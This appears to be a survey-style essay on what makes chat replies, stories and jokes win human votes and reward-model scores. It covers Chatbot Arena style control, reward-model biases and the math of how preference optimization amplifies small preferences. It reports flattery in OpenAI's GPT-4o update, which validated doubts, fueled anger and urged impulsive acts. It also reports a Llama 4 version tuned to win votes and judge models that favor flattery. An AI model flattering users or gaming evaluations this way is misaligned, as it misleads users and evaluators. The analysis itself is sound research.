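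The researchers subtracted the estimated effect of spurious features from each model's score when they could not remove those features from the texts or hold them constant. Like the length adjustments described earlier, this can also remove credit for real quality.

Describable criteria accounted for about 85% of the predictable signal in votes for jokes, but only 57% in votes for stories. The story figure corresponds to the full model's AUC of 0.792 before correction for 70 spurious features. The correction lowered that AUC by about 0.05, which would raise the describable share to roughly two-thirds.

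The figure for jokes covers only those of at least 200 characters, which excludes about 87% of the jokes the researchers had collected and nearly all one-liners, so it is weak evidence about the brief remarks that people usually call witty. The strongest single criterion was "virality", a joke's potential to be shared. A language model that can guess which jokes people will share can predict the vote without necessarily identifying what they like about the jokes.

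The describable share also varied greatly among jokes. For tweets picked by a television comedy show's staff as winners of its hashtag game, the full model reached an AUC of 0.732 and the criteria only 0.529, a share of about 13%. The exact figure is uncertain because the sample had just 80 winners from eight games. For comedy sketches that *Saturday Night Live* either broadcast or cut after rehearsal, criteria and programs did no better than guessing. The models had only the script of each sketch, while the producers had seen it performed.

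The checkable part relies more on surface features than its name suggests. Of the 940 measures that programs computed across all the fields, 918 were text statistics such as length, layout and vocabulary. Program-computed measures alone predicted story votes with an AUC of 0.612 and joke votes with an AUC of 0.584, even with length matched. Surface features therefore help predict what voters like, but only modestly.

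Whether those features count as quality was partly the researchers' decision. One program meant to detect a classical plot gave credit for length, the number of paragraphs and verbs becoming more frequent after the opening. The list of spurious features for the same stories included short, broken-up paragraphs and blank lines, so layout counted as evidence of plot in one measure and as a distraction in another.

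The part of the story votes that the criteria missed seems to involve style as well as ideas. When the two models chose different stories for the same prompt, the full model's choice was the readers' favorite about 1.5 times as often as the criteria-based model's. The researchers also had both models rank machine-written stories. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria-based model favored a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, with plenty of escalation and payoff. The full model favored a first-person account with a distinctive voice and no dialogue. No one voted on these stories, so the example shows only how the models' standards differ.

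## What makes a chat reply likeable to voters

On the website Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, visitors type any prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. Voters judge the whole reply and aren't asked about charm, so researchers have to estimate afterward how much the reply's manner mattered.

### Taking style out of the ranking

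In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, tried to explain why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group added four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

As before, *s* is a model's score. Each *z* measures how the two replies differ in length, headings, lists or bold text, and each γ is the weight of that difference. For length,

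z = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

Dividing by the combined length makes 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) matter more in short replies. The result is 0.33 for replies of 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 for replies of 500 and 520. LMSYS then rescaled the differences to make the weights comparable.

In LMSYS's formula, length had a weight of 0.249, far above lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If the weights are per standard deviation, as is usual, a reply one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's wins about 56% of the time. The same increase in lists gives a win rate below 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because replies with lists also tend to be longer.

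The table shows how some models' overall ranks changed.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Layout controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Five models had been tied for sixth place, so small changes in score could move a model many places. LMSYS says Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but with both controls it stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

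The adjusted ranking doesn't isolate substance, because the formula can attribute improvements in substance to length. LMSYS gives the example of a reply that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes it longer and may also make it better. Kornish and Jones faced the same problem when they adjusted creativity ratings for length. LMSYS proposed randomized trials to solve it.

### Why voters liked Llama 3

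A few months earlier, the group had studied a single model, Llama 3. Meta released it on April 18, 2024, and its larger version quickly rose to the top of the site's English ranking. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) compares that version with five leading models of the time. The larger Llama 3 won about half of its contests against each of them.

Llama 3 did best on open-ended requests. It won around 60% of the time on creative ones, such as writing the first chapter of a novel, and did worst on tasks such as math and translation. Against the top three models, its win rate fell from about 50% on the easiest prompts to about 40% on the hardest. Voters write their own prompts, so it would have ranked lower on a site whose visitors mostly asked for math help.

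LMSYS counted a reply as excited if it contained an exclamation mark, and had GPT-3.5 rate how positive, friendly and conversational it was. Llama 3 generally scored higher than its opponents on all four traits. It also scored higher on each trait in the contests it won than in those it lost, but these differences were small, especially for positivity and friendliness, so friendliness distinguished Llama 3 from its opponents more clearly than it explained its wins.

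One voter asked for an explanation of entropy using only words that start with "a" or "t". Llama 3 began, "What an intriguing inquiry!", and three of those four words break the rule. GPT-4-Turbo also broke the rule, beginning with the word "Entropy", but didn't include a greeting. The voter chose Llama 3. In another contest, Llama 3 opened by exclaiming that the user was describing a common phenomenon, and lost to a plainer reply from Claude 3 Opus.

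These results did not come from a small group of fans who voted often. When LMSYS gave every voter equal weight, Llama 3's win rate against all opponents only moved from 54.1% to 54.3%. But the median voter in Llama 3's contests voted only once, so we can't tell from the records whether most individuals consistently prefer friendly replies.

### Cheerful replies and emoji

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to the formula. A language model labeled the replies in each conversation with one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. The table shows the weights with and without the terms for length and layout, then how often replies in each tone beat neutral ones.

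| Feature | Weight, with length and layout controlled | Weight, without those controls | Wins against neutral replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 | 64% |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 | 59% |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 | – |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 | 36% |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 | 54% |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 | – |

Voters tended to prefer cheerful replies, but length had a much larger weight (0.238). Controlling for length and layout reduced the weight for a very positive tone by about a third, so some of that tone's apparent advantage came from such replies being longer or more heavily formatted.

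The win rates exaggerate the effect of tone because they aren't adjusted for anything else, including which model wrote the reply. Chen and colleagues note that recent models seem more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. If the newer models also give better answers, cheerful replies will win more often even if voters don't care about cheerfulness.

Emoji had almost no effect of their own. The labeling model may have treated them as signs of a positive tone, in which case the tone weights already include part of their influence.

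The success of very negative replies is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users ask to be insulted, with prompts such as "Roast me", and reward a chatbot that plays along, which would be a form of wit. But some of these wins may have gone to blunt, correct answers. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* includes a sample reply to a user who asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The chatbot answered that this never happened and called the question nonsense, and the labeling model classed that reply as very negative.

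### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Also in April 2025, Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick. In its announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of the model. That score put the experimental version in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

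The version people could download was a different model. AI News reports that after complaints, LMArena also tested that version, which ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality".

LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and changed its rules (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules had not specifically forbidden customized models, and that Meta had labeled this one experimental. Meta told The Verge that it tests many versions.

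LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental Maverick's contests so that people could read the replies. Maverick's were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents', with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Length appears to have won more votes than the emoji, judging by the fitted weights, although the emoji got the most attention. When Chen and colleagues controlled for style and tone, the experimental Maverick dropped in the ranking, as did xAI's Grok-3.

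Developers who test many versions privately can also publish the one that happened to score best. Arena, as the site now calls itself, estimates that this advantage is worth about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks as new votes arrive. Eleven points would raise a 50% chance of winning to only 51.6%.

The episode shows that two models sold under the same name can rank far apart when a developer tunes one of them to appeal to voters. It doesn't isolate the effect of chattiness, because the two versions may have differed in much more than style.

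### Finding the traits that predict votes

LMSYS chose in advance which features to measure. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) instead used a language model to find differences between replies, drawing on contests between Llama 3 and either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o read small batches of paired replies and proposed traits that distinguished the models, such as a formal or a friendly tone. Two other models then judged which reply in each pair showed more of each trait. Each judged every pair twice, with the replies swapped the second time, and if a judge's verdict on a trait changed with the order, that verdict counted as a tie.

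In the comparison, Llama 3's replies were funnier, more conversational and less likely to comment on ethics than its rivals' replies, and they used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often. Voters tended to prefer replies with humor, bold or italic text and fewer ethical remarks. The ten most useful traits predicted which model had written a reply 80% of the time, but predicted the vote only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A standard list of traits that GPT-4o wrote without studying the replies predicted votes about as well.

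The effect of humor depended on the task. On prompts for writing or general chat, voters tended to prefer humorous and emotionally expressive replies. On science, math and coding prompts, they tended to prefer replies without humor or emotional expression, and logical rigor mattered most.

Dunlap and colleagues caution that a reply may seem engaging, and win, because it is accurate and clear. They also warn that the judging models make many mistakes and tend to favor their own writing. Llama 3 was one of the two judges, which may have made its own replies look more appealing.

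Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets for traits that voters like. They represented each reply as a vector, much as semantic-distance software represents words, and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, summarized each difference using about four of 32 features. Another model then described each feature in words, based on five pairs of replies in which that feature was strong.

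The researchers kept a description of a feature only if it also fit that feature in other pairs of replies. They excluded prompts with objectively correct answers, then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning, holding word count constant.

On Chatbot Arena, these features predicted votes nearly as well as a reward model trained on the same data (AUC 0.700 against 0.716). Much of the remaining variation in votes may therefore come from individual taste or chance, although a better reward model might explain some of it.

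Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold text raised a reply's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. LMSYS found only tiny weights for layout, but the two results aren't directly comparable. LMSYS gave each model its own score, while Movva and colleagues did not control for which model wrote the reply. If stronger models also use more formatting, the 19-point figure includes some of the effect of their better answers. The two results also use different units and cover different kinds of prompts.

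Refusing the user's request had the largest effect on the site. A reply that did so was 31 percentage points less likely to win, and one that avoided sexual descriptions was 14 percentage points less likely. In many of these contests, one model correctly refused a harmful or sexual request and the other complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 clearest cases and recalculated the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, while a version of Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. A model that seems easygoing may therefore have won some of its votes by complying with requests that its rivals refused.

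The study appeared in 2026, but its newest votes come from 140,000 conversations dated April 17 to July 25, 2025, which LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes. These votes may not show how voters react to the humor and warmth of newer models.

### Raters who want opposite things

Movva and colleagues also compared the same traits across five of the collections. They used a language model to judge 10,000 pairs from each, including, for example, which reply was more informal or which made a flippant joke instead of giving substantive advice.

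Flippant jokes raised a reply's chance of winning on Chatbot Arena and Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred an informal, expressive tone with jokes, exclamations or emoji. In PRISM, a dataset where participants discussed contentious subjects, informality lowered a reply's chance of winning more than any other trait in the comparison.

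These differences may come more from the conversations than from the people. PRISM encouraged participants to discuss topics such as abortion and religion, where someone who usually enjoys jokes may find one out of place. The Reddit collection contains forum comments, where one-liners are normal. To separate the effects of taste and context, researchers would need the same people to judge jokes in both settings.

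A trait's win rate can be misleading without context. In the Community Alignment dataset, replies that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, even though 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. One losing reply answered a request for formal outfits by recommending thrift shops. The raters probably objected to an irrelevant lecture, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalize the subject even when a user asks about it.

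Community Alignment records who made each choice, so it contains clear evidence of differences among individuals. Most of its raters disliked paragraphs where a list was possible, and replies in prose were 48 points less likely to win. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters preferred paragraphs. Giving each reply a single score counts that minority's preference as error.

Adjusting for each rater's layout preference improved predictions of their later choices only slightly, raising the AUC by about one percentage point after 16 conversations. The researchers chose layout partly because it seemed safe to personalize, whereas a chatbot that adapts to its user's political views could create an echo chamber.

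### Charm and flattery

Voters may like a reply for its charming manner or because it flatters them by saying what they want to hear. A charming reply can kindly explain that a business plan will fail, while a flattering one would praise the plan anyway. LMArena's tone labels don't separate the two, since a "very positive" reply can be cheerful, highly encouraging or both.

User feedback can easily favor flattery, as OpenAI found when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in late April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a sycophantic model that tried to please users by validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

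OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favor agreeable replies and probably made the problem worse. The company presented this as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

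Before release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the model. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of replies and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test designed to detect sycophancy. The company released the update anyway because of the users' favorable response, and later called that decision wrong.

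OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday night it was changing the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Praise that is pleasant in one reply may become tiresome or harmful over weeks, but people who rate or vote on a reply have usually seen only the conversation so far.

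Raters don't always prefer agreeable replies. In Community Alignment, an optimistic framing that left out criticism raised a reply's chance of winning by 12 points. But Movva and colleagues found that Reddit voters preferred replies that were critical and stressed harmful consequences, perhaps because they were judging advice to someone else, which may have made it easier for them to reward candor.

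To measure the effect of warmth separately from flattery, researchers could ask people to choose between warm and plain versions of the same honest verdict. They could then keep the warmth the same and change the verdict to what the user hopes to hear. None of these vote analyses includes either comparison, so they can't show how much of voters' preference for cheerful replies is a preference for flattery.

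## What scoring models and reward models learn from the ratings

Psychologists score some creativity tests with models trained on human ratings, much as AI developers score responses with reward models. Researchers usually test both kinds of model by checking how often their scores agree with human judgments of responses outside the training data. That figure doesn't show which features of the text produce the agreement, so researchers also alter or remove features and see how the scores change.

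### Automated originality scorers

Psychologists can score the alternate uses task with language models such as OCSAI and CLAUS. OCSAI is a version of GPT-3 trained on 27,217 answers and their human ratings. CLAUS is a smaller model trained on 136,621 answers in 12 languages. OCSAI's scores for people's answers have correlated with human ratings at up to 0.81.

Domanti and colleagues tested whether these scorers treat people's and machines' answers alike. They collected 4,813 uses for a shoe and a fork, 1,265 from 81 students and the rest from GPT-4o through ChatGPT. OCSAI, CLAUS and GPT-4o scored every answer. The researchers then cut each answer down to its core idea and ran the scorers again. For example, a description of a portable Zen garden with sand and a rake might become "Portable Zen Garden".

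The table shows how much higher ChatGPT's average was than the students' on a scale from 1 to 5. The figures are approximate because the paper gives separate averages for the more and less creative halves of the students, and the table uses the midpoint between them.

| Scorer | Full answers | Core ideas only |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | −0.05 | not scored |
| OCSAI | +0.21 | +0.14 |
| CLAUS | +0.29 | 0.00 |
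| GPT-4o | +0.77 | −0.35 |

Domanti and colleagues conclude that controlling for elaboration reversed the scorers' preference for machine answers. But they compared ChatGPT with only the more creative half of the students, which they selected separately for each scorer using that scorer's own ratings. Against all the students, about two-thirds of OCSAI's preference for ChatGPT remained. This fits an earlier study by Arora and colleagues, who did not divide their human participants and found that OCSAI still scored machines' core ideas higher.

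GPT-4o's scores depended most on elaboration. Its average score for ChatGPT's answers fell from 3.49 to 2.06 when the details were removed. Unlike OCSAI and CLAUS, GPT-4o was not trained specifically on ratings of unusual uses, so it probably did not learn to give higher scores for detail from those raters. It may have learned this from more general preference training, since voters on Chatbot Arena also tend to choose longer replies.

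The human ratings don't show whether OCSAI and CLAUS learned to favor detail from human raters. The two raters never scored the core ideas alone, and 94% of their scores for the full answers were 2, so there was little variation that elaboration could have caused.

### What an accuracy figure rests on

Reward models can reach about 95% accuracy on the objective tasks in RewardBench, a standard test that emphasizes factual errors, unsafe replies and failures to follow instructions. A model could score that well without any taste in writing. If 90% of the pairs of replies have a mistake in just one reply, and the model always catches it, guessing on the other 10% would give it 95% accuracy overall.

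*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a test that leaves out such mistakes. Twenty language models wrote stories, poems, speeches, advertisements and other texts. An automatic filter removed about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative. A pair of texts entered the test if at least two of three annotators favored the same text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too far apart. That left 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

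Four standard reward models, which return only a number for each text, picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average. Three reward models that write an analysis before choosing averaged about 65%. The best of them reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese.

Ying and colleagues infer that judging creative quality requires reasoning in words, but some of their other results count against this. Fourteen general-purpose language models averaged 53.9% accuracy, and the ones built to reason before answering did no better than the rest. OpenAI's o3, for example, was right on 48.1% of the English pairs. One of the three analysis-writing reward models scored only 50.3% in Chinese. The best model's advantage may therefore come more from its particular training than from reasoning itself.

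The models behind the 52.7% also differ widely. One standard model was right on 62.6% of the English pairs, far more than chance would explain. Two others have identical scores in all eight English genres, which looks like a copying error in the results table. One of those two, AceMath-7B, is a reward model for mathematics, so its poor judgment of poetry is unsurprising. It scored 18.2% on Chinese poems, but most of the percentages for that genre fit a sample of only 11 pairs, which would mean it got two right.

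The preferred and rejected texts are only loosely matched in length. Preferred English texts average 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, but a few very long texts produce much of that gap, and the medians are 962 and 792. A bias toward longer texts should have helped the standard models here, yet they did badly. Their bias toward tidy layout may have hurt them, because the guidelines tell annotators to give low scores to writing that follows a rigid template, such as a subheading at the start of every paragraph.

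Given these results, a reward model with high general accuracy may not be able to distinguish good stories from dull ones. Its accuracy may come almost entirely from pairs in which one reply is wrong, unsafe or off topic. When both replies are acceptable, its scores depend on whatever weaker cues it has learned.

### Reward models for stories and captions

A reward model can learn to tell human stories from machine stories without learning what makes a story good, because the two differ in so many ways. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *StoryAlign* when they trained a reward model with human stories as the preferred examples and machine stories as the rejected ones. When it had to pick the best of four stories written from the same premise, the model was right less than 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

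Xia and colleagues suspect that the model relied on superficial habits of language. It can't simply have learned to recognize human prose, though. In 509 of the test's 1,133 sets, the best story is the only human one. A model that always found it, and guessed in the other sets, would have an accuracy of

0.45 + 0.55 × 0.25 = 0.59

The model must have learned something that separated the human and machine stories in its training data but worked much less well on the test stories.

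The researchers then assembled about 100,000 new pairs, many of them designed to make the two stories more alike:

- About 6,000 pairs contain two human stories from the same category or column on the Chinese website Douban, with the more widely read one as the preferred story.
- About 30,000 set a human story against a version that a language model had deliberately damaged, for instance by changing only the ending.
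- About 10,000 contain two machine-written continuations of the same opening. The preferred one came from a model that had seen how the human author continued.
- The rest, a little over half, contain two machine stories and rely largely on language models to decide which is better.

A reward model built on the small language model Qwen3-8B and trained on these pairs was right 75.0% of the time, up from 53.5% without the training. The best existing model, GPT-4o, reached 66.3%. Several general reward models did worse than guessing, and one was right only 14.9% of the time. Existing models did especially badly when a person had written the best story, so they often gave machine-written stories higher scores.

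The 75.0% figure partly measures agreement with other language models, because four of them ranked the machine stories in the test. People checked those rankings, or replaced them when the models disagreed strongly. Another automatic judging method was right on 94% of the sets with only machine stories, but on 54% of the sets that included a human story.

The new reward model may also rely on a shortcut. The stories it selected had more extreme variation in sentence length than the stories marked as best in the test. Xia and colleagues suggest that the model learned to treat uneven sentence length, which is common in human writing, as a sign of quality.

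Readers' votes are an alternative to machine judges. LitBench, which Fein and colleagues released in 2025, contains 43,827 story comparisons from Reddit. Ying and colleagues object that these votes also reflect popularity and timing.

Professional judgments avoid that problem but are expensive. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, started with just over 4,000 pairs of story continuations that screenwriters had compared. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro analyzed each pair twice, once in each order. The researchers kept about 1,400 analyses that matched the screenwriters' verdict in both orders, and trained a reward model to write similar ones. They then trained it further, rewarding correct verdicts on the remaining pairs and on extra pairs on which several language models agreed.

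On 500 new pairs, this model matched the screenwriters 68.3% of the time. Gemini matched them 60.0% of the time, and a standard reward model of the same size 54.1%, which is barely distinguishable from chance in a sample that small. This is stronger evidence for written analysis than WritingPreferenceBench provides, because both reward models started from the same language model. However, only one of them learned from Gemini's analyses. The extra pairs may also have passed on any biases that the agreeing models share.

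Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict which of two New Yorker cartoon captions the public had rated higher. They used 5,580 pairs from 279 contests and gave the model a description of each cartoon and a machine-written explanation of each joke. The table compares the model's accuracy on other contests with that of their five experts.

| Judge | Top 10 against about 1,000th | About 30th against about 300th |
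|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o after training | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average expert | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Majority of the five experts | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Best expert (Bob Mankoff) | 85.3% | 68.0% |

According to the paper's text, the trained model scores slightly below Mankoff, although a table caption says it outperforms him. On the easier pairs, the gap between them could be due to chance. The comparison also favors the model, because "accuracy" here means agreement with the public. The model was trained on thousands of the public's choices, while the experts were asked which caption they found funnier.

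Asking untrained models to play a character who might vote in the contest helped little. The best character, a female lawyer, raised GPT-4o's accuracy on a smaller sample from 73.5% to 76.5%. Training on voters' actual choices helped much more, but it would also teach the model any preference the voters share for easy wording or familiar names.

### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can find out which features raise a reward model's scores by altering a reply and comparing the scores, as Kornish and Jones did when they padded product ideas and compared people's ratings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features this way: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness.

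A language model first rewrote a reply to strengthen one feature, for example by turning a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list. It then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so any habits of the rewriting model should appear in both. They made 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

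Four reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time and the longer version higher 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority of the three people in 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed in only about 15% of pairs for structure, but in over 50% for jargon and vagueness, which is no better than chance.

These were general questions, not requests for stories or jokes, and a majority of three is a noisy measure when people are nearly indifferent.

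### Biases that models copy and biases they add

Reward models seem to have learned their preference for lists from people. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one reply contained a list, annotators chose that reply 65.5% of the time. The people who judged the altered pairs also favored lists about as often as the reward models did.

The two percentages measure different things, so the rise from 65.5% to 89.5% does not necessarily mean exaggeration. A 65.5% win rate corresponds to a Bradley-Terry lead of 0.64. If a reward model learns exactly that lead and then scores two replies that differ only in layout, it will score the list higher every time, because comparing two fixed scores involves no chance. Counting which version scores higher will therefore make even an accurately learned mild preference look nearly unanimous.

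Jargon is a better example of a bias that the models added. Annotators chose the reply with more jargon in 54.4% of the training pairs where the replies differed on it. Yet when jargon was the main difference, people chose it much less often than the reward models did. One altered reply replaced a plain remark about blood pressure and body weight with one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". In ordinary replies, technical terms may accompany real expertise, which annotators have good reason to reward. Because the terms appear more often in winning replies, a reward model can learn to favor them even where there is no expertise behind them.

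If this is what happened, the raters did not have the bias, which arose because a feature they valued tended to appear in the training data alongside one they didn't. The same could happen with creative writing if, for example, better writers use rarer words. A bias the raters didn't have may also come from the language model that the reward model is built on. Typicality bias, a preference for text that a base language model finds probable, could in principle come from either source.

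Reward models can have similar overall preferences to people and still disagree with them on particular replies. In pairs with a flattering version, the reward models favored it slightly less often than people did, but still disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs. Language models acting as judges were clearly biased toward flattery, choosing the flattering reply roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

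### Training the reliance out

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by training them on more altered replies. They rewrote rejected replies from the training data to add jargon or another feature, then trained the models to keep choosing the originally preferred replies. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same.

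Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points respectively. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and rose by 3.8 for flattery and 4.7 for structure. The models' preference for structure had been about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery slightly weaker, so training against those features moved them further from human preferences. A developer who wants to match raters should therefore correct only the biases that raters don't share, but one who wants to measure the quality of ideas may need to correct the shared biases as well.

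In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted existing training pairs instead of writing new ones. They cite earlier work which found that the longer reply is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward.

RM-Bench, which was used to measure this reliance on style, pairs correct replies with incorrect ones. Each reply comes in a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting such as headings and lists. A bias toward elaborate replies helps a model when the correct reply is the more elaborate one and misleads it when the incorrect reply is.

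The method estimates how each of 74,508 training pairs affects the model's errors. The researchers sampled many slightly different versions of the trained reward model and recorded each version's loss, a measure of error, on the training pairs and on RM-Bench. They then calculated what they call the susceptibility for each pair:

χ = −Cov(loss on RM-Bench, loss on this pair − average training loss)

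If the versions of the model that do well on a pair of replies also do well when style misleads, giving that pair more weight should reduce the model's errors in such cases. Wang and colleagues combined the estimates into one weight per pair, aiming for fewer errors where style misleads and accepting more errors where it helps. They then trained a new model on the reweighted data. About 5% of the weights were negative. For those pairs, they swapped the labels, which trained the model to prefer the reply the dataset had marked as worse.

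| Comparison | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Style favors the correct reply | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both replies have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Style favors the incorrect reply | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |

After the correction, the model's accuracy rose 14.2 points on pairs where style misleads and fell 14.0 points on pairs where style helps. Some of that loss is harmless, because the original model got some of those pairs right only because it favored elaborate replies. On chat questions, the correction almost equalized accuracy, which had been 90.5% when style helped and 29.9% when it misled, and was about 66% in both cases afterward. Accuracy on code barely changed.

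A more serious drawback appeared on RM-Bench prompts that touch on safety but deserve an answer. The correct reply to these prompts is usually a full answer and the incorrect one a short refusal. Accuracy on them fell from 96.3% to 52.2% when style favored the full answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected reply was a short refusal and the longer reply deserved to win. A follow-up experiment confirmed the cause.

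Using separate targets for chat, code, math and two kinds of safety prompt reduced the loss in accuracy where style helps to 5.6 points, and still raised accuracy by 10.2 points where style misleads. But accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler version. Both versions had an advantage on RM-Bench because the researchers also used it to choose the weights.

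Without recalculation, the weights reduced the bias in smaller and larger models of the same family, and they partly worked on a model from another family. This suggests that much of the reliance on style comes from the preference data, not from a quirk of one model. Reweighting by length alone performed far worse, so the weights did more than penalize length.

The method depends on knowing which reply is correct, and RM-Bench provides this for every pair. To use it on stories or jokes, researchers would first need pairs in which the better idea has the plainer wording, and human judges who like elaborate wording might not recognize such pairs.

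## Why optimization enlarges a small preference

A preference too slight to notice in any one rater can dominate a trained model's writing. The reward model scores responses that match the preference slightly higher, and preference optimization then makes the model write such responses much more often. The size of this increase depends mainly on β, the weight that keeps the trained model close to the reference model.

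### From a reward edge to a change in frequency

For a single prompt, the training maximizes the sum over all responses *y* of

π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Here r(y) is the reward of a response, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, and π(y) is its probability under the trained model. Suppose training has found the best possible π. Moving a little probability from one response to another then can't raise the total, which is true only if r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) has the same value for every response. Solving for π(y) gives

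π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Training therefore multiplies each response's old probability by e^(reward/β), and Z rescales the results to sum to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) takes this solution from earlier work and builds its method on it, so the solution also describes the target of training without a separate reward model.

For two kinds of response, Z cancels:

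new odds = old odds × e^(reward difference / β)

Juzek and Ward's participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time, which corresponds to a reward edge of about 0.096. Suppose 10% of the reference model's replies have a feature with this edge, and nothing else in the reward depends on that feature. The table shows how common the feature becomes at different values of β. The 10% and the values of β are illustrative.

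| β | Odds multiplied by | Replies with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 22.5% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 93% |
| 0.01 | about 14,900 | 99.9% |

The lower values of β are not extreme, since *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. But β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward strengthens the optimization as much as halving β does.

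The table gives the end point of ideal training, but real training can fall short of that point or overshoot it. Developers may stop early, which leaves the feature rarer than the table predicts. A real model also can't adjust the probability of each response separately. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model can't represent the ideal solution, a small β drives it toward a few high-scoring answers instead of the ideal varied mix. Training does enlarge small preferences in practice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from human feedback dramatically amplified a slight preference for longer replies.

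### Which features spread

The example assumed that the feature adds the same reward to every reply. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a theorem that doesn't need this assumption. Let *g* be any bounded measure of a response, such as 1 if it contains a pun and 0 if it doesn't. Then

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β)

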